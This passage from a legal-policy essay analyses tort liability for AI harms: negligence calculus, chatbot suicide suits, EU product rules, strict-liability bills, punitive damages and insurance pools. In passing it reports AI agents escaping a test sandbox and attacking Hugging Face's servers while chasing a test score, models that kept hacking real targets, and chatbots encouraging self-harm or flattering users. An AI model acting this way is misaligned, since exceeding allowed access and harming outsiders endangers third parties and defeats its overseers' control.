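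Hugging Face falls somewhere between them, because it suffered a type of event that the Act lists, but on a far smaller scale. The smaller scale would probably weaken its claim in court, because the Act's framework duties concern only catastrophic risk. Plaintiffs in the chatbot cases have not made this argument. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of eight early suits plead negligence per se, but under criminal laws on aiding suicide and, in one case, manslaughter.

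### The arithmetic of reasonable care

Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion in *The T.J. Hooper*, later gave the best-known formula for deciding whether somebody was careless. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If B is less than P × L, leaving out the precaution is negligent. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the right comparison is usually with the amount by which the precaution reduces the expected loss:

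B < (P without the precaution − P with it) × L

Suppose a $5 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 billion loss from 2% to 1%. The expected loss falls from $20 million to $10 million. The safeguard therefore saves $10 million for $5 million, and a developer that leaves it out is careless. The result depends heavily on the probabilities:

| Chance of the loss without the safeguard | Chance with it | Expected saving | Is leaving out a $5 million safeguard careless? |
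|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | $10 million | Yes |
| 1% | 0.5% | $5 million | Break-even |
| 2% | 1.9% | $1 million | No |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | $1 million | No |

The developer is careless if the safeguard reduces the risk by more than half a percentage point, but nobody can measure that difference for a type of accident that has not happened yet. If these are yearly probabilities, a developer would need about 600 accident-free years to be 95% confident that its risk was below 0.5%. Smaller failures are easier to count, but Anthropic's six intrusions in 141,006 test runs are still consistent with a true rate of about 1.6 to 9.3 in 100,000, assuming the runs were independent. Nobody knows what fraction of intrusions would cause a billion-dollar loss.

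The potential loss (L) and the burden of taking precautions are also open to argument. If the potential loss is $10 billion, the safeguard in the last row saves $10 million in expected losses and the answer changes. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts far above $1 billion, so the company would struggle to argue that L is small. A developer might also say that the burden of pausing for two months would be $500 million in lost sales. If the potential loss were $1 billion, the pause would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk by at least 50 percentage points.

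It is easier to show that a developer should have taken a cheap precaution. Disconnecting a test machine from the internet might cost $50,000 in staff time and inconvenience, which is worth paying if it has at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing a $1 billion loss. The parties can disagree widely about the probability and still agree that the precaution was worth taking. Negligence law is therefore much better suited to punishing a developer for carelessly leaving a test machine connected than for declining to pause.

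A developer that has passed the test once still needs to know when to stop adding safeguards. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, states that care is efficient at the point where the cost of a little more equals its benefit to society. A second $5 million safeguard that cut the risk from 1% to 0.8% would prevent only $2 million in expected harm, so the developer could reasonably leave it out. Economists derive this result by assuming perfect information, which frontier developers lack.

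Juries rarely do these calculations. California's standard instruction asks them what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation, so an ignored warning may sway them more than an expert's estimate. Such warnings are now easier to find. Ryan Calo told The Straits Times that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

### Causation and damage

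The plaintiff also has to show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. According to Weil, OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, so the company could argue that a slightly stricter version of the same test environment would have failed too. It could not make that argument if the missing precaution was leaving the tests switched off after 5 July.

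Many breaches of a framework do not cause any harm. If a developer forgets to publish a summary of its tests, a victim would have to prove that somebody would have read the summary and prevented the harm. If the developer skips outside testing, the victim would have to prove that the testers would have found the problem and that the developer would have fixed it. A regulator can penalise both failures without proving that either one caused harm.

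A further difficulty in chatbot cases is that a person's own decision comes between the chatbot's answer and the harm. The parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with severe epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her medication and hide the plan from her doctors. She died in February 2026. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* describes a study in which 11 AI models endorsed a user's position 49% more often than people did, but notes that such research does not prove this tendency caused Wan's death. To prove that, her parents will need her conversations and medical records. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT.

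In California, the defendant's conduct need not be the only cause of the harm, so long as it was a substantial factor. Death and bodily injury count as damage, but purely psychological harm may not, depending on the state. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* cites a December 2025 ruling in a case about online gambling addiction, which held that New York law requires a physical injury for product liability claims.

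### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability lets an injured person sue over a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The plaintiffs in the chatbot suits allege defects in the product's design and in its warnings.

California has two tests for a design defect. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the second, the court weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits, much as it would under the Hand formula. But in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court held that once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The uncertainty about probabilities would then count against the developer, not the victim.

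A failure to warn means that the manufacturer did not adequately warn of a danger that it knew or could have known about. A developer's own test results are useful evidence for such a claim, particularly if the developer recorded a danger in a long technical report but did not mention it to ordinary users. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court allowed later repairs as evidence in strict product liability claims, so a plaintiff could also cite safeguards that OpenAI added to ChatGPT after a death.

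Product liability applies only if the chatbot is a product and not a service. OpenAI described ChatGPT as a "software based service" in the Californian proceedings (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026), and in October it told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). If judges agree, plaintiffs will have to rely on negligence.

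Courts hearing claims against social media companies have distinguished between a product's features and the content on it. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user. The judge upheld the verdict in June, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform" (Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*). Basing liability on design avoided Section 230, the federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Meta says it expects higher courts to overturn the ruling.

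An AI developer has a weaker claim to that protection because its own model writes the answers. But features are harder to separate from content in a chatbot. A lack of age checks is clearly a matter of features. A model's tendency to agree with its users is harder to classify, because it comes from training but appears only in the words the model produces.

### Where the chatbot cases stand

Megan Garcia brought the first major case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had formed an intense attachment to a character on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented personalities. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the main claims to continue. According to Moody's, the judge reasoned that they arose from defects such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, not from the ideas the chatbot expressed.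 The judge was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

Lawyers disagree about how much this settled. The National Law Review says the court found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq says the question remained open. The judge treated it as a product when deciding that the case could continue, but no trial followed. In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four other suits, on terms that were not immediately available (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The ruling is therefore at most persuasive authority, which other courts do not have to follow. Character.AI has since gone bankrupt (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*), so anyone who sues it now will have to compete with its other creditors.

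The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* rely more directly on a safety framework. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him information about methods. Their seven claims include design defect, failure to warn and negligence.

The Raines say that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model to one week to launch it a day before a Google event. They cite press reports that employees were dismayed to see the Preparedness Framework treated as an afterthought. This may persuade a jury that OpenAI rushed the launch, but the framework covered catastrophes, not the danger to a single user, so following it fully might not have saved Adam.

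Their evidence about the product looks stronger. They allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nothing ended the conversations. They cite ChatGPT's refusal of requests for copyrighted text as proof that a safer design was feasible. They also point to OpenAI's later tests, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on handling single questions about self-harm but 73.5% in longer conversations, which are closer to how Adam used it.

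OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It says the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). It also blames his "misuse" of the product, because its terms of service prohibit users from asking for advice about suicide. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The misuse defence is weak if OpenAI could foresee that distressed teenagers would break that rule, and its self-harm filters suggest it could.

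In February 2026 the San Francisco court grouped *Raine* with eleven other suits under one judge, who can rule once on the legal questions they share. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Four more people sued in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

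A federal court has also let a suit against OpenAI continue over a man who killed his mother and himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT. The court decided only that a similar state court case did not displace the federal one (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths*, 2026). By early December, public reports mentioned no verdict against OpenAI in any of these cases.

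### Europe's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly defines software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. The directive replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The older law still governs earlier products, so a court may first have to decide when a company "placed on the market" an online model that it keeps updating. The directive does not cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

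Only individuals can claim, though their insurers and consumer organisations can act in their place. Individuals can recover for death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for professional purposes, and damage to data that they do not use for professional purposes at all. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have claimed. A manufacturer is also not liable for a product that it never put on the market, which would probably rule out claims over an attack by a model under internal testing.

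Suppose the veterinary practice is in Dublin and uses an agent released in 2027. The owner of the dead dog could sue the agent's manufacturer without having bought anything from it. If she presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the label and the vet's prescription, the court could order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence while protecting its trade secrets. That evidence might include logs and test results.

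She would still have to prove a defect, damage and causation, but the court must make certain presumptions in her favour, which the manufacturer can rebut:

- It presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
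- If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, it presumes that point once she shows that it is likely.

These rules address the problem Weil identified, that the developer holds the evidence, but they give safety frameworks a smaller part. A voluntary framework is not a mandatory safety rule, so breaking one does not trigger the presumption. Breaching the AI Act might, but only if a court accepted that the Act's duties on systemic risk are meant to prevent harm to a single person or animal. A victim relying on S.B. 53 in California would face the same difficulty. Manufacturers also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can remove it. That defence could matter a lot for frontier models, because developers often cannot explain how their models behave.

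In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove by giving victims access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among the legislators. Industry groups and several governments had argued that the directive was unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the product directive, and the Commission was trying to reduce the number of rules for technology companies. As a result, a business harmed by an AI agent still depends on each member state's ordinary negligence law.

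### Should following a framework protect a developer?

Some proposals would give developers a safe harbour, which protects them from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. The original version of California's S.B. 813, a 2025 bill that did not become law, would have given developers a defence against injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified their model. Dean Ball proposed a similar arrangement that year. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many claims over tools used by professionals such as doctors, if the developers publish information about how their models work.

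There are good reasons to give developers credit in liability claims for following a strict safety framework. Juries judge precautions after an accident, when the danger looks more obvious than it did before. A developer that cannot tell in advance what the law requires may spend money on whatever looks good in court. Credit for following a strict framework would also offset the incentive to write a vague one. Ohio has taken a similar approach to cybersecurity since 2018, giving businesses a defence against some data breach claims if they follow a recognised security standard.

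But Ohio's businesses do not write the standards they follow. If an AI developer had a safe harbour for following its own framework, it could gain immunity by promising very little, and it would have much less reason to deal with dangers that the framework does not mention. If OpenAI did not break its framework in July 2026, full immunity would have left Hugging Face without a negligence claim, however many warnings OpenAI had missed.

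Existing law sensibly treats compliance with a safety rule as evidence of reasonable care, but still allows a jury to find that a careful company would have done more. A legislature that wanted to reward good frameworks could presume reasonable care where an independent body set the standard and checked that the developer met it. The presumption should cover only the risks the standard addresses, and a developer should lose it if its staff knew of a danger the standard had missed.

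## Strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance

A negligence claim requires the victim to show what a careful developer would have done differently, but a strict liability claim does not. A developer whose agent damaged someone's servers would have to pay whether it had followed its safety framework, broken it or never written one, so it would gain nothing in court by keeping the framework vague. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who doubts that Hugging Face could prove negligence, is a leading advocate of strict liability for frontier AI.

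### The comparison with explosives and wild animals

American law already applies strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and flying rubble from a dynamite blast. The tiger's owner and the blaster must pay for the injuries even if they took reasonable precautions. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, sets two conditions for treating other activities this way. The activity must carry a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

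Weil says that strict liability exists for the risk that remains after a developer has been careful, as in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had a written specification that forbade such conduct, had trained its models to follow it, and ran the tests with very limited network access, but the agents attacked anyway.

The incident is weaker evidence than he suggests, because OpenAI had missed warnings, which makes the attack look more like a failure to take care. Anthropic's models are a better example, because some of them kept hacking after recognising that their targets were real, which Anthropic had not expected. The harm must also be physical, so Hugging Face's losses may not qualify.

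Weil's next premise is that fault is hard to prove. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his main paper, points out that current law does not count refraining from building the system as a reasonable precaution, so the victim loses the case if that was the only safe choice.

A state could respond by making negligence easier to prove, much as the EU's new rules do for product defects. That would help when the developer is hiding the evidence, but not when nobody knows what reasonable care consists of. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) notes that negligence law also only requires developers to adopt precautions that are already well established. Under strict liability, a developer saves money by inventing better precautions, because it does not have to pay for accidents it prevents. TechNet (2026), a trade group for technology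 companies, is therefore wrong to claim that liability without fault removes the incentive to invest in safety.

Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models is plainly not in common use, because it requires enormous computing resources. But the Restatement treats power lines and gas mains as in common use even if a single company runs them, because they reach most buildings. ChatGPT seems similar in its reach, but an unreleased model in a hacking test does not. The comparison with explosives therefore works best for internal testing, which the EU may be unable to regulate.

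An older version of the Restatement, which California's courts have used, also weighs an activity's value to the community. Critics of strict liability worry that it would discourage useful innovation. Weil replies that it discourages only activities whose risks exceed their benefits, but this is true only if the developer receives all the benefits. Suppose a model would earn its developer $1 billion, benefit everyone else by $3 billion, and cause $2 billion of expected harm. Society would gain $2 billion, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion and would not release the model. Weil would solve this with grants, tax credits and prizes for beneficial work. That is better than letting developers injure people without compensating them, but it depends on the government subsidising the right projects.

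### The Rhode Island and New York bills

Legislators in two states have proposed a version of Weil's idea. Under both bills, a developer is liable if its AI system does something that would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime had "an adult human of sound mind" done it, and nobody using or modifying the system was to blame. This is closer to an employer's liability for its staff than to the rule on explosives, because the system itself has to misbehave.

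The table compares Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) with New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

| | Rhode Island (H 8052) | New York (A 8833) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any AI system | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million |
| Who counts as a developer | Whoever trains or fine-tunes a model | Whoever does the initial training |
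| Who can claim | Anyone injured | Injured people who were not using the model |
| When the developer escapes strict liability because of a user or modifier | They intended the conduct, or it resulted from their negligence | They intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it |
| Claims the defences block | All, including existing negligence claims | Strict liability only |

Many torts depend on a state of mind, so both bills presume that the system had the state of mind a person behaving the same way would have had. The developer can rebut the presumption, but not by arguing that software has no mental states. TechNet calls this an unworkable legal fiction. It is a fiction, but the law needs some way to distinguish an agent that breaks into a server from one that follows a bad link, and comparing the agent with a person is a sensible start.

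The bills also share two defences. One protects a developer if its model met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. The other covers a "capabilities failure", where the model performs worse than its user expected but does nothing that would be wrongful in a person. If the veterinary practice's agent printed ten times the right dose, neither defence would help the developer much, since a person who made that mistake would probably be careless. If the agent missed a rare drug interaction that a competent person would also have missed, the developer would owe nothing.

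The Rhode Island bill's defences would also block claims under existing law. A developer that trained its model carelessly could escape an ordinary negligence claim because the model had behaved as well as a person would. Some victims would therefore be worse off than they are now.

TechNet's objection about open models is stronger against Rhode Island's bill than New York's. Rhode Island's bill could make a student who fine-tuned and published a small model liable for a stranger's use of it, if the stranger was not at fault. New York's thresholds would exclude almost every small developer. They would still cover a large company that released a frontier model openly, which seems right because the company chose to give up control of it.

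Neither bill fits internal testing well. In July OpenAI was both the developer and the user of its models. New York's strict liability rule would not apply if OpenAI could have anticipated the attack, and Rhode Island's would not apply if OpenAI's carelessness had caused it. OpenAI could then avoid strict liability by pointing to its own mistakes, though Hugging Face could use the same mistakes to prove negligence. Legislators could fix this by excluding the developer from the definition of a user.

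Neither bill has passed. BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026) records that on 26 March a Rhode Island committee recommended holding H 8052 for further study. Castro (2026), in *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI*, lists the bill among the session's failures. A narrower version had stalled the same way in 2025. Alex Bores's New York bill went back to an Assembly committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025). Public reports mention no vote since, and the bill expires when the legislative session ends at the end of December.

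### Harm too large to pay for

Even a perfect strict liability rule deters a developer too little when the possible harm exceeds its assets. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay full damages judgment-proof. Suppose a developer with $10 billion of assets is considering a project with a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million. But the developer can lose only $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 million, and it has no financial reason to spend $2 million on a safeguard that would remove the danger.

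Compulsory insurance would help a little. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover. That much could let a small developer pay for a serious accident, but it would hardly affect a company like Alphabet, Google's parent, whose net assets are in the hundreds of billions. It would also leave a $1 trillion disaster almost entirely uncovered.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) when an AI system causes an accident that could easily have been much worse. The developer would then pay for the risk of the larger disaster as well as the harm that occurred.

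Suppose the same project also has a 10% chance of a smaller accident that does $10 million of damage. To make the developer bear the $100 million of expected uninsurable harm, the court would have to award $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened, because 10% of $1 billion is $100 million. Weil's formula gives the same result:

Punitive damages = N × (C ÷ E) × R

N is the expected uninsurable harm, $100 million. C is this victim's compensation, $10 million. E is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected, which is 10% of $10 million, or $1 million. R measures how much precautions against this accident would also reduce the risk of disaster, compared with precautions against other accidents from the same system. If R is 1, the award is $1 billion.

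R is meant to stop a developer from leaving a danger in place and cheaply preventing only the small accidents that would reveal it. If a billing error has nothing to do with an agent's ability to attack power stations, R is close to zero and so are the punitive damages.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives or coerces 100 people into taking part, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm. If deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss was $2 billion, and he would award each participant $20 million in punitive damages. The $2 billion total is right only if the harm to participants was certain to happen. If its chance was one in ten, the developer would pay only one time in ten, so the total award would have to be $20 billion.

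The remedy therefore depends on small accidents being much more common than disasters:

| Chance of the $10 million accident | Punitive damages needed | Ratio to compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion | 100 to 1 |
| 1% | $10 billion | 1,000 to 1 |
| 0.1% | $100 billion | 10,000 to 1 |

By the last row, the award itself is too large for most developers to pay. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if warning accidents are rare.

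The award also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If one expert puts the chance of disaster at 0.01% and another at 0.1%, the award in the first row is either $1 billion or $10 billion. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil replies that juries need only be roughly right on average, because companies change their behaviour based on what they expect to pay. He also notes that regulators must estimate the same risk before they have seen how a system fails. Both replies are reasonable, but an award ten times too high may bankrupt a company even if awards are right on average.

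### American limits on punitive damages

American courts award punitive damages only for especially bad conduct, usually malice or recklessness. In California a plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and a company is normally liable for punitive damages only if a senior manager took part in the conduct or approved it. So punitive damages would be unavailable in most of the cases for which Weil wants strict liability. He thinks courts could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness but are unlikely to, because they would have to change the rule for all cases, not just those involving AI.

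A legislature could remove that obstacle, but not the constitutional limit on the size of punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a jury awarded $145 million in punitive damages against an insurance company, on top of $1 million in compensation. The US Supreme Court struck down the punitive award, saying that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process. It added that when compensation is already substantial, the limit may be one to one.

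In the example with a 10% chance of an accident, Weil's remedy requires punitive damages of 100 times compensatory damages. If courts capped the ratio at nine to one, they could award at most $90 million in punitive damages. The developer's expected cost from those damages would be $9 million, or 9% of the expected uninsurable harm. With a one-to-one cap, it would be 1%.

Some precedent supports higher ratios. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that the relevant potential harm was to the plaintiff, and that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all the victims of a $1 trillion disaster would be outside the lawsuit, so Weil's remedy would probably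 require the Supreme Court to change its position.

The proposal in Trout (2024), *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, would avoid the ratio problem by having the government charge developers a fee for each training run, before anything goes wrong. In this example the fee would be $100 million. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, and pay more for answers that were more common than respondents had predicted. In theory this rewards honesty, provided that each respondent expects most of the others to be honest. The government could also ignore a developer's answer when setting that developer's own fee. Because the fee would depend on what experts believe, it would be wrong if they all overlooked the same thing. The fee would still give developers a clearer signal than a rare and unpredictable verdict.

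### When insurers act as regulators

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careless customers more, inspect them, or refuse to cover them. It could also make following a safety framework a condition of cover, which would turn a voluntary promise into a contractual one. But insurance also makes customers less careful, because somebody else pays for their mistakes. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, asks when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh this loss of care.

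Trout's best example is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on the findings. It covers only one industry and has a monopoly on certain compulsory cover, so a competitor cannot copy its safety research and undercut its prices. Mutual insurers, which are owned by their customers, also tend to be good at preventing losses, because their members pay for one another's accidents and know the business well enough to notice when one of them is careless.

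Competing insurers in a new market often do much less to prevent harm. They may sell small policies cheaply, exclude the worst risks and wait to see what claims come in. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can save money by keeping everyone's standards low. Strict liability removes that incentive because the insurer then saves money only by preventing harm.

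A law that only required developers to have insurance could therefore achieve little. If it required about $100 million of cover and allowed exclusions, insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the largest companies would use "captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent. Trout would instead require a few frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes and would ban captives. Insurers told Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year, and Trout expects them to refuse to cover more than about $500 million. The government would then have to encourage developers to form a mutual, or force insurers to create a joint pool.

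A $2 billion policy would cover only 0.2% of a $1 trillion disaster. Its main purpose would be to create an organisation whose staff study how such a disaster might happen. But insurers have struggled to price individual companies' risk of being hacked, and frontier AI is less familiar. If they based premiums on a developer's size because they could not judge its safeguards, a developer that isolated its hacking tests properly would pay the same as an equally large one that did not. Trout replies that insurers could still demand specific safeguards, and that high premiums would at least discourage developers from expanding too fast.

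Weil wants the insurance requirement to apply from internal deployment or earlier, because a policy that began at public release would not have covered the OpenAI tests involved in the July 2026 incidents.

### Insurers' exclusions

Without a mandate, insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude these risks. AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

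In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Its definition of generative AI includes any trained system that can create text or code. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that, under the broadest exclusion, a company's general liability policy no longer covers bodily injury, property damage or advertising injury arising from generative AI. If such a system mislabelled a medicine, a veterinary practice with this exclusion might have to pay for the resulting harm itself.

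Insurers fear many claims at once more than a single large one. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error. Although some insurers are leaving, Carrier Management (2026) quoted a prediction in July that others would cover AI for an additional premium.

The largest developers cannot buy as much cover as they want. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models covers at most $50 million, while specialist insurers put the biggest companies' potential liabilities at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Those insurers have an interest in a large estimate, but Anthropic's share prospectus, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, also warns that even the whole insurance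 industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### The nuclear industry's pool

The nuclear industry had the same problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover a major reactor accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators bought about $60 million of private insurance, the government covered another $500 million, and the Act capped liability for an accident at the total. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with a pool funded by the industry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the current scheme, in which private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the industry jointly covers about $13 billion more, and the government is responsible for the rest. The paper recommends a similar structure for AI, with the government demanding security and transparency measures in return for its support.

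The shared layer gives every operator a reason to care about the others' safety, because each would have to contribute after an accident at another operator's plant. Divided among about 95 American reactors, $13 billion comes to roughly $137 million per reactor. If five frontier developers shared the same sum, each would owe $2.6 billion, enough to give it a reason to care how its competitors run hacking tests.

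The government's layer of coverage has been less useful for safety. Trout notes that the government used to charge each nuclear plant a fee based on its maximum power output, so an operator could not lower the fee by being more careful. Weil objects to the whole model because it leaves the public to pay for the worst accidents. He thinks this is tolerable for reactors, which regulators know how to make safe, but not for frontier models, which nobody knows how to make safe.

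Congress could adopt the pool without the limit on liability. It set that limit in 1957 because companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors without one, but frontier AI developers are already building their models without one.

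## Dividing responsibility between developer, deployer and human operator

The nuclear industry's pool works partly because everybody knows who operates a reactor. Responsibility for an AI agent is harder to assign, because several companies and people usually shape what it does.

In a larger, hypothetical version of the veterinary practice's mislabelled medicine, a developer trains a general-purpose model. A medical software firm fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on pharmacy records and sells it as an agent to a hospital, which connects it to its label printer. A pharmacist has to approve every label, and gets through 400 in an eight-hour shift, or one every 72 seconds. One night, after the hospital has switched to a supplier that states drug strengths in different units, the agent prints labels for ten times the right dose. The pharmacist approves them, several children suffer permanent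 injuries, and a jury puts the damages at $90 million.

| | What it controlled | What it could have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's general training | That the model sometimes confuses units | Train the model to avoid this, or warn customers |
| Software firm | The fine-tuning and built-in instructions | That its pharmacy records used only one set of units | Test the agent on other suppliers' drugs |
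| Hospital | The agent's access, the supplier and the pharmacist's workload | That the units had changed | Block any dose above a fixed limit |
| Pharmacist | The final approval | The child's weight and the usual dose | Reject the label |

This is more what Krook calls a "many hands" problem than a responsibility gap. In a "many hands" problem, so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual seems to blame. Here, any of the four could have prevented the injuries, and each can blame the other three.

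### Four principles for dividing a loss

One approach is to hold whoever had control responsible. That seems fair, but control is a matter of degree. The pharmacist made the final decision on every label but had almost no influence over how often the agent made mistakes.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi instead proposed putting the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose the hospital could have added a dose limit for $20,000, while the developer would have had to spend $5 million to stop its model confusing units. The dose limit is cheaper if only one hospital uses the model, but if 1,000 do, their limits would cost $20 million in total, so it would be cheaper for the developer to fix the model.

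Some people think whoever profits should pay. A Californian campaign group argued in 2025 that those who "reap the benefits of AI must also accept the risks". This is a good argument against letting developers off entirely, but it does not settle how to divide a loss, since the hospital also profits if it needs fewer pharmacists.

The remaining option is to hold whoever can pay liable, usually the developer or a company with good insurance. This compensates victims, but it prevents few accidents if the company that pays could not have done anything differently.

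Calabresi's test is the best starting point because it is the only one of these that aims directly at reducing injuries to children. Ability to pay is more useful for deciding who should cover the loss when one of the responsible parties has no money.

### Why an employer's liability does not reach the agent

If the pharmacist is an employee and her carelessness caused the injuries, the hospital is vicariously liable for them, however carefully it hired and trained her. It is not automatically liable for the agent in this way. As Weil explains, the law does not treat AI systems as employees or as legal persons with duties of care, so an agent cannot commit a wrong for which someone else is liable.

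Weil considers who would be liable if the law did give AI systems such duties. A nightclub is liable if its bouncer handles a customer too roughly, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while pursuing the test score OpenAI had asked for, which resembles the first case, so OpenAI would probably be liable. If a model instead pursued a goal it had acquired by accident in training, the company would probably not be liable.

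That would be strange, because a model with its own goals is arguably the more serious failure by its developer. The comparison also leaves unclear which company is the employer. The hospital's agent works for the hospital, so the hospital might have to pay for faults in a model it had no part in training. The Rhode Island and New York bills avoid both problems by making the developer liable when no user is at fault.

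Courts can hold deployers liable more simply, by treating what an AI system does as the deployer's own conduct. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot said that Moffatt could book a flight and then apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website said that passengers could not claim the discount after travelling, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

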